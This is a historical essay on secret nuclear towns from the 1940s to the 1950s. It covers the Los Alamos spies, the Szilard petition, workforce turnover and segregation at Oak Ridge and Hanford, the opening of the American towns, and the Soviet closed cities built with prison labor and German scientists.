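The New York Times suggested in 2020 that Seborer probably knew more than the other three. Carr disagrees, arguing that Seborer worked on electronic circuits and that the rules would have kept him from most other secrets. Carr's conclusion that Fuchs was more important is convincing, but his argument about Seborer's access assumes that people followed the rules. According to the Department of Energy, patrols at the laboratory found about thirty unsecured documents per week of night shifts, and policy allowed safes to stay open while an authorized person was watching them.

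The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 49 months after the American test. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved it one to two years. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, thought that it could have built a weapon by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence. These estimates cover all the spying, and there is no sound way to divide the time saved among the four spies at Los Alamos. Fuchs surely accounts for most of it. Yuli Khariton, the leading Soviet weapon designer, wrote after the Cold War that the whole Soviet people should be deeply grateful to Fuchs. Hall probably helped mainly by giving the Soviets more confidence in Fuchs's reports. Greenglass's contribution was minor, and Seborer's is unknown. The Soviets still had to mine uranium and build reactors, which limited how much time any spy at Los Alamos could save.

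### The argument over using the bomb

The best-known protests against using the bomb on Japan without warning began in Chicago, where the scientists worked under secrecy rules but lived in an ordinary city. In June 1945 a committee there under the physicist James Franck wrote the Franck Report, which urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on uninhabited ground first and warned that a surprise attack would make an arms race harder to prevent.

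Szilard followed with a petition to President Truman. In the final version, *Szilard petition, July 17, 1945*, he and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the full terms. Szilard had sent an earlier draft to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In his cover letter of July 4, he pointed out that people blamed Germans for their silence about immoral acts. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* shows that Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser the same day, looking for something to use against Szilard.

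Military control may explain why debate was stifled at Oak Ridge, but it explains Los Alamos less well. Many people at Oak Ridge were willing to sign the petition until the authorities stopped it on the grounds that it revealed the existence of a usable weapon. Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, adds that Groves delayed its delivery to Truman until the bombs were ready. At Los Alamos, the petition got no further than Teller and Oppenheimer. Teller had received it and meant to collect signatures, but "Oppenheimer talked me out of it," he told an interviewer quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. By Teller's account, Oppenheimer argued that scientists had no business applying political pressure.

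Teller's account puts the responsibility on Oppenheimer, whom he later testified against. But in a letter to Szilard that July, Teller had presented the refusal as his own decision, writing that using the bomb in combat might even be the best way to make people understand it. Even so, Oppenheimer clearly opposed the petition, and he sat on the scientific panel that had told the government in June that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

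Another possible explanation is that the scientists at Los Alamos were too busy. They were preparing the July 16 test, while much of Chicago's work was finished and its staff had time to think about consequences. People at Oak Ridge, also a closed town, were ready to sign, which suggests that workload or Oppenheimer's influence mattered more than the fence. Scientists at Los Alamos did discuss the consequences, though. The physicist Robert Wilson recalled calling a meeting there on what the bomb would do to civilization. Oppenheimer advised him against holding it but came anyway, and convinced Wilson that the war should not end with the bomb still a secret.

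## Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the opening of the American towns, 1943–1958

Most of the people living behind the Manhattan Project's fences worked in the production towns, Oak Ridge and Hanford, and did not know they were helping to build a bomb. The army asked them to accept many of the same conditions as the scientists at Los Alamos but could not tell them why, so it had to rely on pay, housing, entertainment and vague appeals to patriotism.

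### A town that outgrew its plans

Before building Oak Ridge, the army gave about 3,000 people notice to leave their land, according to the National Park Service's *African Americans at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge* (2019). The first plans were for a town of 5,000 people, but by the fall of 1943 the estimate had risen to 42,000, according to the Department of Energy's *Oak Ridge Town Site*. By the summer of 1945 the town and its surroundings had 10,000 family homes, 4,000 trailers, 3,000 plywood huts and 89 dormitories. The total cost was more than $100 million.

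The department counts 61,000 residents that summer, well below the usual figure of 75,000. The Y-12 National Security Complex's *A brief overview of some historical details* (2013) quotes the higher figure from Groves's memoirs. The two counts may cover different areas. Groves also gave a peak workforce of 82,000, so on either count thousands of workers must have commuted.

By 1945 Oak Ridge had ten schools, 165 shops and other retail outlets, and a swimming pool, according to WTTW's *Oak Ridge, Tennessee*. Charles Johnson and Charles Jackson, who wrote the standard social history, *City Behind a Fence*, found no adequate precedent for the town. The closest comparison they found was a frontier town, and one early resident felt "a touch of the Klondike" about it.

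Armed guards manned seven gates and could search anyone who came in. Inside, badges showed each person's job and clearance level. Construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue, while the senior scientists, who knew the goal, wore white. Billboards told workers to leave behind whatever they had seen, done or heard. Some recruiters knew no more than the people they hired. Phil Gardner, who traveled more than 100,000 miles to find workers for Hanford, recalls in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Phil Gardner’s Interview* that nobody told him anything about the project. People in Knoxville, the nearest city, greeted Oak Ridge with suspicion and resentment, and many called the newcomers "furriners".

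Secrecy also hindered trade unions. To win recognition at a new plant, a union normally had to petition the National Labor Relations Board, which held a public hearing. The number of workers at Oak Ridge and even their job titles were secret, so a hearing would have revealed a good deal about the plants. When craft unions petitioned in 1944, Groves met their leaders at the White House and persuaded them to wait. The army set up its own grievance procedure instead, but only a fellow employee could represent a worker, because an outside official might learn too much. In June 1945 the contractor that ran one plant dismissed fifteen workers after a walkout at its power house. Even after the war, an intelligence officer sat in on union meetings at Oak Ridge, and officers reviewed the locals' letters to their national headquarters. These details come from the personnel volume of the army's *Manhattan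 District History*, a fairly frank account written for internal use. The board held regular elections at Oak Ridge in 1946, but Hanford's unions were still unrecognized at the end of that year.

### Segregation behind the fence

Tennessee's segregation laws did not bind the army at Oak Ridge because it was a federal installation, but the army imposed strict segregation there anyway. According to the National Park Service, it had a local model in the segregated work camps of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that had built the region's dams.

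The architects' first plan for Oak Ridge included a "negro village" at the eastern end of town, with housing similar to that of white residents. When the town grew faster than expected, the planners dropped the village and put most Black residents in plywood huts called hutments. A Guardian article that Fuller (2025) quotes describes them as "barely superior to tents". Up to five people shared each one. A woman could visit her husband's hut only with a clearance and papers proving that they were married, according to The Marginalian's (2013) review of Denise Kiernan's book *The Girls of Atomic City*. White workers could get dormitory rooms or family houses. At both Oak Ridge and Hanford, Black workers had only laboring and service jobs.

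The army's official volume on the town never mentions Black workers or segregation. The most vivid accounts are two articles that the reporter Enoc Waters published in the Chicago Defender, a national Black newspaper, in the winter of 1945–46. One reported that Black children could not go to school at Oak Ridge, and the other compared the hutments to the shantytowns of the Depression. Later writers have relied heavily on Waters and have also used a history that Elizabeth Peelle, a chemist at one of the plants, compiled in 1960 after consulting about 50 people. Peelle was collecting evidence for a campaign against segregation and did not cite documents, but the campaigners had little reason to invent conditions that many of their neighbors remembered.

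The army was the main source of evidence about its own conduct toward Black workers at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and outsiders had few ways to check it. President Roosevelt had banned racial discrimination in defense jobs in 1941, and a federal committee investigated complaints. But the army thought the committee's usual investigations could expose classified information, so its own labor officers reported to the committee on how the sites hired, housed and transported these workers.

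Los Alamos apparently had no Black workers, although it had no segregation laws. About 19 Black scientists and technicians worked on the bomb at the project's main sites, chiefly at laboratories in Chicago and New York, and the National Park Service could not find out why none of them went to New Mexico.

### Why workers left

Hanford had the most trouble keeping workers. About 45,000 people were building it at the peak in June 1944, and most lived in a temporary camp in the desert. Recruiters interviewed 262,040 people and hired 94,307. About half of those who left had been on the job for four weeks or less.

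About a fifth of Hanford's construction workers left each month, as did a slightly smaller share at Oak Ridge. Many blamed illness or poor conditions. In the army figures Wellerstein reports, 19 percent of those who resigned at Hanford said they were moving elsewhere, 14 percent had found another job, 13 percent had illness in the family, and only 2 percent complained about wages. Oak Ridge workers gave much the same reasons, though a larger share complained about living conditions.

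An episode at Hanford in 1943 suggests that pay accounted for more than 2 percent of departures. The du Pont company, which built and ran the site, had its workers on a 58-hour week. In August it cut the week to 48 hours, against Groves's advice, and steamfitters, electricians and other scarce craftsmen began leaving much faster. In September Groves ordered a 54-hour week. Turnover fell and recruiting improved. The army concluded that longer hours, which meant bigger paychecks, often worked better than interviews or recruiting drives. Workers who quit for better pay could truthfully say they had found another job, so the stated reasons probably understate the effect of wages.

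The project's secrecy can explain only part of the turnover. Workers in most war industries changed jobs often because there were more jobs than people to fill them. The army's personnel volume lists secrecy among several further difficulties, with isolation, poor housing and transport, and repeated changes to the construction program. Builders who were used to finishing a job in a few months also disliked staying for years.

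### What managers did about it

From August 1943 the army ran exit interview offices, whose staff tried to persuade departing workers to return to their jobs or take others on the same project. The staff had some power over those who refused, because a worker who quit while his employer still needed him could not get a certificate of availability, and without one, wartime labor rules technically barred him from other employment for sixty days. This was a mild form of exit control and, judging by the turnover rates, it did not stop many people.

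Most of the other measures were inducements. At Hanford, new recruits had been arriving by train in the middle of the night to find no hotel and nobody waiting, and some left at once. Managers sent a welcoming committee to meet the trains. They also offered to repay the rail fare of anyone who worked satisfactorily for four months, and to pay the fare home after seven.

The exit interviews showed that people missed the ordinary facilities of an American town. Experienced construction workers found conditions better than average, but those who had come from cities to take their first construction or factory job did not. The army built cinemas, baseball diamonds, tennis courts and dance halls. It also opened nursery schools for working mothers and persuaded nearby merchants to stay open at night, so that workers wouldn't take a day off to shop. According to the personnel volume, none of this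 fully replaced the "bright lights" of a city, but it helped a great deal to keep workers on the job.

Managers appealed to patriotism too, with billboards, film trailers and company newspapers. In late 1943 Hanford ran an eight-week attendance contest between the trades, during which absenteeism fell from 9.8 to 6.9 percent. A "Stay on the Job" campaign the next summer drew about 50,000 visits to displays of American weapons and captured German and Japanese equipment. In May 1944 the army and the federal manpower agency sent a special team to each site to deal with labor shortages. The teams reported that the people in charge were already doing an excellent job. The personnel volume takes this as proof of success, but each team included a representative of the project, and the construction force was close to its peak by that summer anyway. Still, the plants opened with enough people to run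 them.

### What not knowing did to morale

Security ruled out the usual publicity about the importance of the work, and the personnel volume lists this as a cause of turnover. Other war plants could tell employees which bombers or tanks they were helping to build, but these workers saw enormous plants going up and little coming out, and had to take the value of their jobs on trust.

Something similar happened at Hanford in 1944, when the army still could not find enough pipe fitters and released about 200 soldiers with the right skills to work there as civilians. Managers noticed that their arrival also convinced the other workers, in every trade, that the job must be important if the army would give up soldiers for it, an effect nobody had planned. The news of Hiroshima later gave the soldiers at Los Alamos a similar sense of their work's importance.

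But ignorance alone did not drive people away. Most Oak Ridge plant operators knew no more about the purpose of their work than the builders did, yet their turnover was well under half the construction rate. A little over 40 percent of the operators who left had been fired, so even fewer chose to leave. Operators had steadier work than the builders and a better chance of a proper home. It seems more likely that knowing the purpose helped people tolerate bad conditions than that ignorance drove them from good ones.

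The psychiatric evidence is too thin to show that people broke down more often at Hanford and Oak Ridge than in other crowded war towns. Robert Bubenzer, the Hanford supervisor who compared the place to a prison, recalled widespread drunkenness and depression and "a number of nervous breakdowns". He blamed loneliness and homesickness, in a camp that separated men from women and sometimes husbands from wives, and did not mention secrecy. Oak Ridge had a psychiatrist, Eric Kent Clarke, whose role Kiernan describes in her book, but his presence does not establish that breakdowns were unusually common there.

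Knowing the purpose of the work was also a strain. Elsie McMillan, a physicist's wife at Los Alamos, remembered drinking more at parties there than anywhere else, to relieve the feeling of "God, am I doing right?" *Recreation and Leisure at Los Alamos* (2017), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, includes her account along with other residents' fond memories of skiing, square dancing and amateur plays. Few people at Oak Ridge could have had such doubts before August 1945, because they did not know what their work was for.

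### Peace

When Japan surrendered, the scientists lost the purpose that had kept them at Los Alamos, and the best known had university posts waiting. Oppenheimer resigned as director in October 1945, Hans Bethe returned to Cornell University, and Enrico Fermi moved to Chicago. Those inclined to stay did not know whether the laboratory had a future. Congress did not create the Atomic Energy Commission until the summer of 1946, and the commission did not take over until January 1947. In Wellerstein's view, the uncertainty let the organization Groves had built decay. That winter's water shortage must also have encouraged people to leave.

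The whole project shrank from about 69,000 people in operations and research in May 1945 to 38,000 at the end of 1946. The army's labor office tried to keep the most useful of the workers who were losing their jobs by referring them to other sites, and many of the scientists and technicians among them went to Los Alamos or to the laboratory at Oak Ridge. Los Alamos was recruiting from sites that were closing while it lost its own leaders to the universities. Oak Ridge's future was also uncertain until 1949, when the commission guaranteed that its plants would keep running, according to Gawne's short history for Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

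The commission kept the rest mainly by spending heavily on the town. Clayborne Carson, an army veteran who became a security inspector there in 1947, was probably the town's first Black resident. His son, later a historian and the editor of Martin Luther King's papers, remembered integrated schools and a new three-bedroom home that the family could not have afforded elsewhere, but also racist remarks from his sports coaches. In 1950 the town's barbers walked out rather than cut the hair of William Stone, another Black inspector. Stone complained to the commission, whose rules banned discrimination, and it eventually ruled in his favor.

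### Oak Ridge opens, against a vote

In June 1948 John Franklin, the commission's manager at Oak Ridge, announced that he intended to open the town. He thought the commission could protect the plants just as well by fencing each one and putting guardhouses on the roads leading to them. He also realized that the government could not go on supporting the residents as it had during the war.

Many residents were appalled. A town meeting voted 152 to 17 to keep the gates closed, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *The transformation and second birth of Oak Ridge, Part 1* (2013), and a local newspaper poll also found that a majority were content with the existing arrangement. But Gawne describes the opponents as a minority. The meeting is poor evidence either way, since fewer than 200 people voted in a town of tens of thousands, and people who dislike a change are more likely to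 turn up. The poll suggests, though, that the opponents were more than a few malcontents.

The residents' objection was partly financial. The commission was handing the town's services over to subcontractors, and residents had come to see those services as part of their pay, although nobody had promised this. Because the subsidies had arrived with the fence, they could reasonably suspect that the subsidies would end when the fence came down.

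The commission went ahead anyway. It recruited many residents to committees to plan a celebration, and the new local newspaper printed pictures of the committees' leaders. On March 19, 1949, a line of cars half a mile long waited outside the main gate while Vice President Alben Barkley and several film stars joined the crowd inside. An electrical pulse from the Oak Ridge reactor burned through a ribbon, and the public drove in.

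The residents were right about the subsidies, but the change took years. The government still owned the houses, and in 1953 Oak Ridge voted by a wide margin against incorporating as a self-governing city. That year Waldo Cohn, who chaired the residents' advisory council, proposed integrating the schools, and angry residents forced him to give up the chair. Limited integration began in 1955. When the commission began offering tenants their homes at a discount in 1956, they quickly accepted. By June 1958 it had sold all but three of the town's 3,526 single-family houses, according to the Historical Marker Database's *Oak Ridge in Anderson County, Tennessee*.

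### The last American gates

Los Alamos stayed closed eight years longer. The commission considered taking down the town's fence in the early 1950s but hesitated because of the Cold War and the laboratory's work on the hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 its regional office recommended opening the town by the middle of 1955 while keeping the controls around the laboratory unchanged. The government took more than three years to act. It eventually decided that the gates cost too much, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

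Residents had grown attached to the fence, as many residents of Russia's closed towns would later be to theirs. The army had built it to protect secrets, but for these families it had become a way to keep strangers out at public expense. The Central New Mexico Community College's *The History of New Mexico* says they opposed opening the town because of nuclear-age fears and the closeness of a small community. Some argued for the "safety of children and grandmothers". Dolores Heaton, who grew up there, remembered that there was no crime and that she could stay out until two in the morning. Children received their own passes at the age of six, and parents could take the pass away to keep a child from leaving the Hill.

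Los Alamos opened its gates with little warning on February 18, 1957. Newspapers disagreed about how residents reacted. The Santa Fe New Mexican reported that only three had contacted the commission about the decision, two of them in favor. The Albuquerque Journal found the town "flabbergasted" and quoted people who were sorry that they would have to lock their doors. Both papers are quoted in the Los Alamos Historical Society's *Los Alamos Notes Little Effect From Opening Its Gates*, whose title suggests that the fears came to little. A drive-in burger restaurant operated for a while on the site of the main guard station, but controls around the laboratory itself stayed in place.

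## Building the Soviet closed cities, 1946–1953

In 1946, Soviet security officials began work on a weapons laboratory at a former monastery in the forest about 250 miles east of Moscow. They finished sealing it off in 1948, the year the American manager at Oak Ridge announced that he wanted to open the town. They eventually closed ten towns for the nuclear weapons program, and prisoners did much of the building.

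### Why Sarov

The Soviet atomic project began on a small scale in 1943, when the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of a new research center in Moscow, Laboratory No. 2. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin's government set up a Special Committee to run a crash program. Its chairman was Lavrenty Beria, the head of the NKVD, the security ministry that also ran the prison camps. A new agency, the First Main Directorate, managed the work and had virtually unlimited access to people and materials, according to *New Perspectives on Russia's Ten Secret Cities* (Bukharin, Cochran and Norris, 1999).

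*The Soviet "Los Alamos"*, a short history of the Sarov site, explains that Kurchatov's laboratory was unsuitable because nobody could test large explosive charges in the middle of Moscow. Kurchatov looked for another location with the physicist Yuli Khariton and General Pavel Zernov, an industrial manager. They chose Sarov, where the Bolsheviks had closed a famous monastery in the 1920s. The buildings had since housed a colony for young offenders and a wartime munitions factory, so the designers would have workshops from the start. The surrounding forest would give them space for their tests.

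On April 9, 1946, the Soviet Council of Ministers (1946) ordered that part of Laboratory No. 2 become Design Bureau No. 11, or KB-11, on the site of the factory. It appointed Zernov as chief and Khariton as chief designer, and told the Institute of Chemical Physics, where Khariton had made his career, to assign its main staff to the theory of nuclear explosions. Although the order was top secret, it used "jet engine" to mean an atomic bomb. A further plan called for the first four laboratories to open by the end of 1946 and six more by the following summer, but research did not begin until 1947.

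### A town without a name

In July 1947 the authorities of the Russian republic removed the settlement of Sarov from their administrative records. Officials also left its residents out of the census. Over the years they called it Base 112, Site 550, Yasnogorsk and Kremlev, among other names. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017), its most famous name, Arzamas-16, was originally Arzamas-60, after the nearest sizable town, but officials changed the number because they worried it would help someone work out the distance. They named the other nuclear cities the same way, combining the name of a town 50 to 100 kilometers away with a postal number. The plutonium town in the Urals, for example, became Chelyabinsk-40.

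Scientists inside the fence wrote their reports by hand because the authorities did not trust typists. The scientists used "zero points" as a code word for neutrons.

Siddiqi argues that the closed cities took both their physical isolation and their evasive language from the prison camps. The timing fits his argument, since the security ministry gave a group of especially harsh camps cover names such as Lake Camp and Oak-Grove Camp in May 1948, only weeks after managers in the plutonium town introduced new rules for addressing private and official mail. But the Americans had hidden Los Alamos in much the same way without any camps to copy. The camps' influence is easier to see in the workforce.

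### The people who built it

About 10,000 prisoners built the first laboratories and housing at Sarov. Prisoners also worked at the uranium mines, at the plutonium town of Chelyabinsk-40 and at Kurchatov's institute in Moscow, where the building that later became the staff club had been a prison with machine-gun towers. Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* reproduces a 1989 interview in which the physicist Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's deputy, described this. Beria had 10,000 prisoners brought to Chelyabinsk-40 in July 1946, and the camp there held 20,376 by the end of 1947. Officials there had orders to use only trustworthy prisoners, which excluded political prisoners and former prisoners of war, but they did not follow the orders strictly.

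The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who moved to Sarov in 1950, remembered gray columns of prisoners in quilted jackets passing his windows each morning with guard dogs. He also heard that troops had hunted down and killed the prisoners who took part in an armed escape. According to his account, quoted in The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, the authorities then replaced prisoners serving very long sentences, who had little to lose, with prisoners serving short ones.

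Prisoners serving short sentences also posed a problem, because they knew where the laboratory was and would soon be free. In August 1948 camp officials at Sarov released 2,292 people under an amnesty but kept them inside the zone as civilian workers. Many had no proper clothes and worked badly, and they openly objected to being in prison again after serving their time. That December the ministry ordered 2,000 freed prisoners from the Sarov construction site to a special camp in the Magadan region, on the Pacific side of Siberia.

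Medvedev thinks Stalin ordered the deportation himself, because the order's number begins with two zeros. This is weak evidence, since the ministry used that prefix for other top-secret orders too. The deportation itself is much better established, because Medvedev found it in an archival document and Sakharov independently recalled that released prisoners were sent into permanent exile around Magadan. The program's harshest exit control therefore applied to laborers who had completed their sentences and knew nothing about bomb design.

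### Scientists in prison

Sharashkas, which were laboratories and design offices staffed by prisoners, dated from about 1930. Soviet leaders needed engineers who had trained before the revolution but did not trust them. Lateral Magazine's *Science in the Sharashki* describes how they accused these specialists of sabotage and put them to work in custody. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and the future rocket designer Sergei Korolev both worked in a sharashka. Inmates ate better than prisoners in labor camps and could hope for early release.

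KB-11's scientists were legally free, so it was not a sharashka. The atomic project's closest equivalent was Laboratory B, at Sungul in the Urals, which Oleynikov (2000) describes in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*. The geneticist Nikolai Timofeyev-Resovsky headed its radiobiology department. He had worked in Berlin for nearly twenty years when Soviet troops arrested him there in 1945, and he came to Sungul by way of a labor camp in Kazakhstan. At its busiest, the laboratory had almost 300 employees, some of them Germans. Its chemists developed the first Soviet method for isolating several radioactive by-products of fission, but none of its staff won a Stalin Prize, the state's main award for technical achievement.

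Imprisoned scientists can do good work, as Tupolev's prison team did when it designed a successful bomber. Oleynikov thinks the NKVD ran Laboratory B mainly to give useful jobs to people it held, and it never gave the lab an urgent problem. Even so, Beria chose to give the bomb's designers apartments when he could have put them in a sharashka.

### The Germans

Soviet officers brought German scientists east with offers, pressure and force. Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate in physics, went willingly, partly because he didn't think he could compete with American physicists. The inventor Manfred von Ardenne agreed in writing to move, thinking he would be away only briefly. The uranium chemist Nikolaus Riehl had less choice. Two Soviet physicists dressed as NKVD colonels asked him to come to Berlin for a few days of discussions, and "the few days lasted for 10 years". A year later, at 4:15 on the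 morning of October 21, 1946, soldiers surrounded specialists' houses across the Soviet zone and put the occupants on trains. Most of those taken that day had been working on rockets.

The CIA concluded in its 1957 report *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* that the Soviet Union had taken German nuclear scientists "either voluntarily or involuntarily" because it had too few scientists and laboratories of its own. Hunger at home made many Germans more willing to go, and getting food parcels to their relatives remained one of their main concerns in Russia.

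Hertz and von Ardenne each got an institute in a former sanatorium near Sukhumi, on the Black Sea. Von Ardenne recalled that Beria told him to build an atomic bomb. He suggested that his institute enrich uranium instead and leave the bomb to the Russians, because he realized that anyone who built the bomb would never see Germany again. The officials agreed after half an hour. If his account is right, the threat of lifelong confinement had already steered an able scientist away from the most secret work, though Soviet leaders would probably have kept foreigners out of weapon design in any case.

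Other Germans saw their terms change. In 1946 the physicist Heinz Pose hired staff on two-year contracts for Laboratory V, then an open site, at Obninsk, southwest of Moscow. In 1948 the authorities fenced it and let the Germans out only with escorts. Two of Pose's scientists, Karl-Heinrich Riewe and a Dr. Renger, went on strike, apparently hoping that the NKVD would send them home. It jailed them for sabotage, and Riewe was sentenced to 25 years in the camps and effectively disappeared. Oleynikov can't tell whether they were protesting about the fence or about their contracts, which had run out.

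The state let most of the Germans go in the mid-1950s, after moving them to less secret work so that their knowledge would go out of date. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist recruited from a prisoner-of-war camp, had worked at Sukhumi on the centrifuge, a rapidly spinning cylinder that separates the two kinds of uranium. He spent his last two years in a transit camp in Kiev. At a 1957 conference on centrifuges, he realized that his group's results were still ahead of the West's. He patented the design, and the Americans invited him to repeat his experiments in Virginia. Nikolai Sinev, a Soviet engineer who accused Zippe of taking credit for his team's work, said the government did not object to the patent because it wanted to hide that it had centrifuges. Several countries, including Pakistan, later used the method that Zippe had carried out of the Soviet Union in his head.

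### Free to work, not to leave

Soviet scientists at the first closed towns handed over their passports and could not normally travel. Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia* lists exceptions for the death of a close relative, urgent or specialized medical treatment, and natural disasters. Applicants had to prove that the journey was necessary, state their route and sign a pledge of secrecy. Officials then gave them a cover story to use outside the town. Wartime Los Alamos had a similar rule about personal emergencies, but that rule lasted about a year and a half and civilians there could resign. The Soviet restrictions began in peacetime and had no end date. Some of the first scientists at Sarov later admitted that they had expected to leave quietly after the first test.

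A few famous people could refuse to join the project or leave it early, but they faced consequences. Pyotr Kapitsa, a physicist on the Special Committee, thought the Soviet Union should find its own, cheaper way to a bomb instead of copying the American one, and he complained to Stalin about Beria's manners. Stalin let him leave the project at the end of 1945. The following summer Kapitsa lost the directorship of his institute, and he worked for the next several years in a makeshift laboratory at his country house.

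Unlike scientists at Los Alamos, those at Sarov could not discuss their work freely inside the fence. When Sakharov first visited in 1949, his colleague Yakov Zeldovich warned him that there were secrets everywhere and he would be better off not knowing what didn't concern him. "Khariton has taken on the burden of knowing it all," Zeldovich said. Khariton had bodyguards around the clock, and informers reported on everyone else.

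Scientists at Sarov could be bolder than people outside on some subjects. The physicist Lev Altshuler told a visiting commission that he rejected the theories of Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist whose attack on genetics had Stalin's backing, which could have ended his career. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* recounts how Altshuler's boss, Khariton, telephoned Beria, who asked whether Altshuler was badly needed and then let him stay. Altshuler's protection depended on his value to the bomb project and on Khariton's access to Beria, so it could have ended at any time.

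People also worked hard for reasons other than fear. Sakharov knew how terrible the weapon was, but the country had just lost millions of people. He had not fought as a soldier in the war, but the American Institute of Physics' *The Hydrogen Bomb* quotes him as writing, "I felt like one in this scientific and technological war."

### What the state paid

Stalin decided early that the scientists should live well. Holloway describes a meeting in January 1946 at which Stalin told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he needed, and said the state could surely let several thousand people live very well, with country houses and cars of their own. The country was about to suffer a famine that killed at least a million people, and food rationing lasted until the end of 1947.

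Workers in the closed towns received 15 to 20 percent extra pay, and the shops got regular deliveries. In those conditions, a reliable food supply was worth more than a raise. Altshuler, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, called the nuclear sites a "white archipelago" and said that leading researchers earned very large salaries and their families lacked nothing. Life was harder in the plutonium town, where residents had few basic services at first and many drank heavily.

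The biggest rewards came after August 29, 1949, when KB-11's first bomb exploded at a test site in Kazakhstan. Kurchatov, Khariton and several others became Heroes of Socialist Labor, the highest civilian title, and received Stalin Prizes and large sums of money. Kurchatov and Khariton got ZIS-110 limousines, and others got smaller Pobeda cars. The state gave the most senior men furnished houses, paid for their children's education and let them and their families travel free anywhere in the Soviet Union, although they needed permission to leave town.

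The Germans shared in these rewards. Riehl, whose group had worked out how to make uranium metal on an industrial scale, became a Hero of Socialist Labor alongside the director of his plant. Stalin Prizes were ordinarily worth 150,000, 100,000 or 50,000 rubles, depending on the class, and colleagues split the money. After the 1951 tests, Hertz and the German physicist Heinz Barwich each received 40,000 rubles from one second-class prize. Yuri Krutkov, a Russian theorist and former convict who had done the same work, received 20,000.

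According to a well-known story, Beria drew up the 1949 awards list from the punishments he had planned for failure. Those he would have shot became Heroes of Socialist Labor, those who would have received the longest prison terms got the Order of Lenin, and so on. Holloway repeats the story but thinks it may well be apocryphal, and nobody has produced a list of planned punishments. In March 1946, more than three years before the test, the government had also promised rewards on a fixed scale, including cash, houses, cars and free travel for the most important achievements. That scale explains the pattern of awards without a secret list, since the people with the most responsibility would have received the highest honors for success and the most blame for failure. The story is better evidence of what the scientists thought could happen to them than of how the awards were decided.

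### Why the bomb came so quickly

The 1949 test came far sooner than American intelligence had expected. Historians such as Guth, Luescher and Richers (2018) attribute this to Soviet physics, captive Germans, espionage, military industry and the labor camps. Chernyshev, a researcher at the Sarov institute, credits well-chosen priorities, concentrated resources, and talented, enthusiastic staff. These lists don't conflict much, but the causes they name were not equally important.

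KB-11's first bomb was a copy of the American plutonium bomb, based largely on information from Klaus Fuchs and other spies. Kurchatov and Khariton kept the source secret from nearly all of their colleagues, who had to check the information by experiment and calculation. The checking was slow, but it guarded against possible mistakes or deliberate traps in the spies' reports. Zeldovich, Altshuler and two colleagues had worked out a better design before the first test, and KB-11 tested it in September 1951. It weighed about half as much as the copy and had roughly twice the explosive yield. This supports Holloway's view that Soviet designers could have built a bomb without the American plans.

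Soviet scientists copied the American bomb first because they knew it worked. Khariton later explained that nobody could risk a failure when relations with the United States were so tense. Fear of Beria must have encouraged the same caution. Kapitsa worried that copying would leave Soviet science permanently behind, but the Soviet-designed bomb of 1951 suggests he underestimated his colleagues.

Uranium supply probably limited the pace more than the work at Sarov did. In 1945 Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, tracked more than 100 tons of uranium oxide to a leather tannery in the German town of Neustadt-Glewe. Soviet teams took about 300 tons of uranium compounds from Germany in all. Khariton remembered Kurchatov saying that this saved a year. Oleynikov thinks that German materials and scientists together saved up to five years, which seems too high. By Medvedev's figures, the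 Central Asian mines produced enough ore for about 25 tons of uranium metal in 1947 and 50 tons in 1948. The first plutonium reactor needed 150 tons. At that rate of growth, the mines alone could not have filled it until about the end of 1949, a year and a half after it actually started.

Prisoners mattered most at this stage of the program. Few people volunteered to work at the Central Asian uranium deposits, and the whole industry had only about 500 workers at the end of 1944, when Stalin handed it to the NKVD. By 1950 the main combine there had 18,000 workers, 7,210 of them prisoners. Guards can tell whether a man is digging more easily than whether a physicist is thinking about the right problem, which is one reason the state relied much more on privilege at Sarov.

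There is less evidence that fear made the scientists work faster. The government ordered KB-11 to have a bomb ready to test by the start of 1948. KB-11 missed that deadline by twenty months, and none of the leading physicists went to prison for it. Threats worked better on narrow tasks. In March 1948 officials warned the German centrifuge group at Sukhumi that they would end its work unless it separated uranium by April 1, and the group succeeded ten days early.

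Isolation hid the site from the public and gave the designers somewhere to test explosives, but there is much less evidence that it helped them come up with ideas. Sakharov worked out the design for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested in August 1953, while he was living in Moscow in 1948, more than a year before he moved to Sarov. His best-known idea from his early years at Sarov, a reactor that would hold burning hydrogen in place with magnets, came to him after he read a proposal from outside. Oleg Lavrentiev, a young soldier on the Pacific island of Sakhalin, had written to Moscow with his own idea for a fusion reactor, and officials sent it to Sakharov for review.

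## Privilege, confinement and scientific output in the Soviet closed cities, 1953–1991

Stalin died in March 1953, and his successors had Beria shot by the end of the year. They purged many security officers from the nuclear program and moved it to the new Ministry of Medium Machine Building, but they kept the cities fenced. Over the next four decades the closed cities grew from construction camps with laboratories into comfortable provincial towns, and many residents came to prefer living there.

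### A day pass

In 1954 the state began to relax the rule that residents could leave only on business or in an emergency. Plant directors could now let selected workers out for vacations, medical treatment or study, according to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, a history based on published Russian sources. The KGB, the security police, had to agree, and the traveler needed an approved route and had to sign a pledge of secrecy. The state also paid workers a bonus of half a month's salary if they spent their vacations inside the city, which suggests that officials still worried about each trip.

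In 1957 every resident received a pass to leave the city. Bukharin writes that residents could leave for a day whenever they wanted, while Gateway to Russia reports that at first they could go only once a week and could lose the pass for three months if they came back late. Perhaps the cities applied the rule differently. Bukharin points out that by then the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles that could reach Western Europe, so a leak could no longer put the whole program at risk as it might have in 1948.

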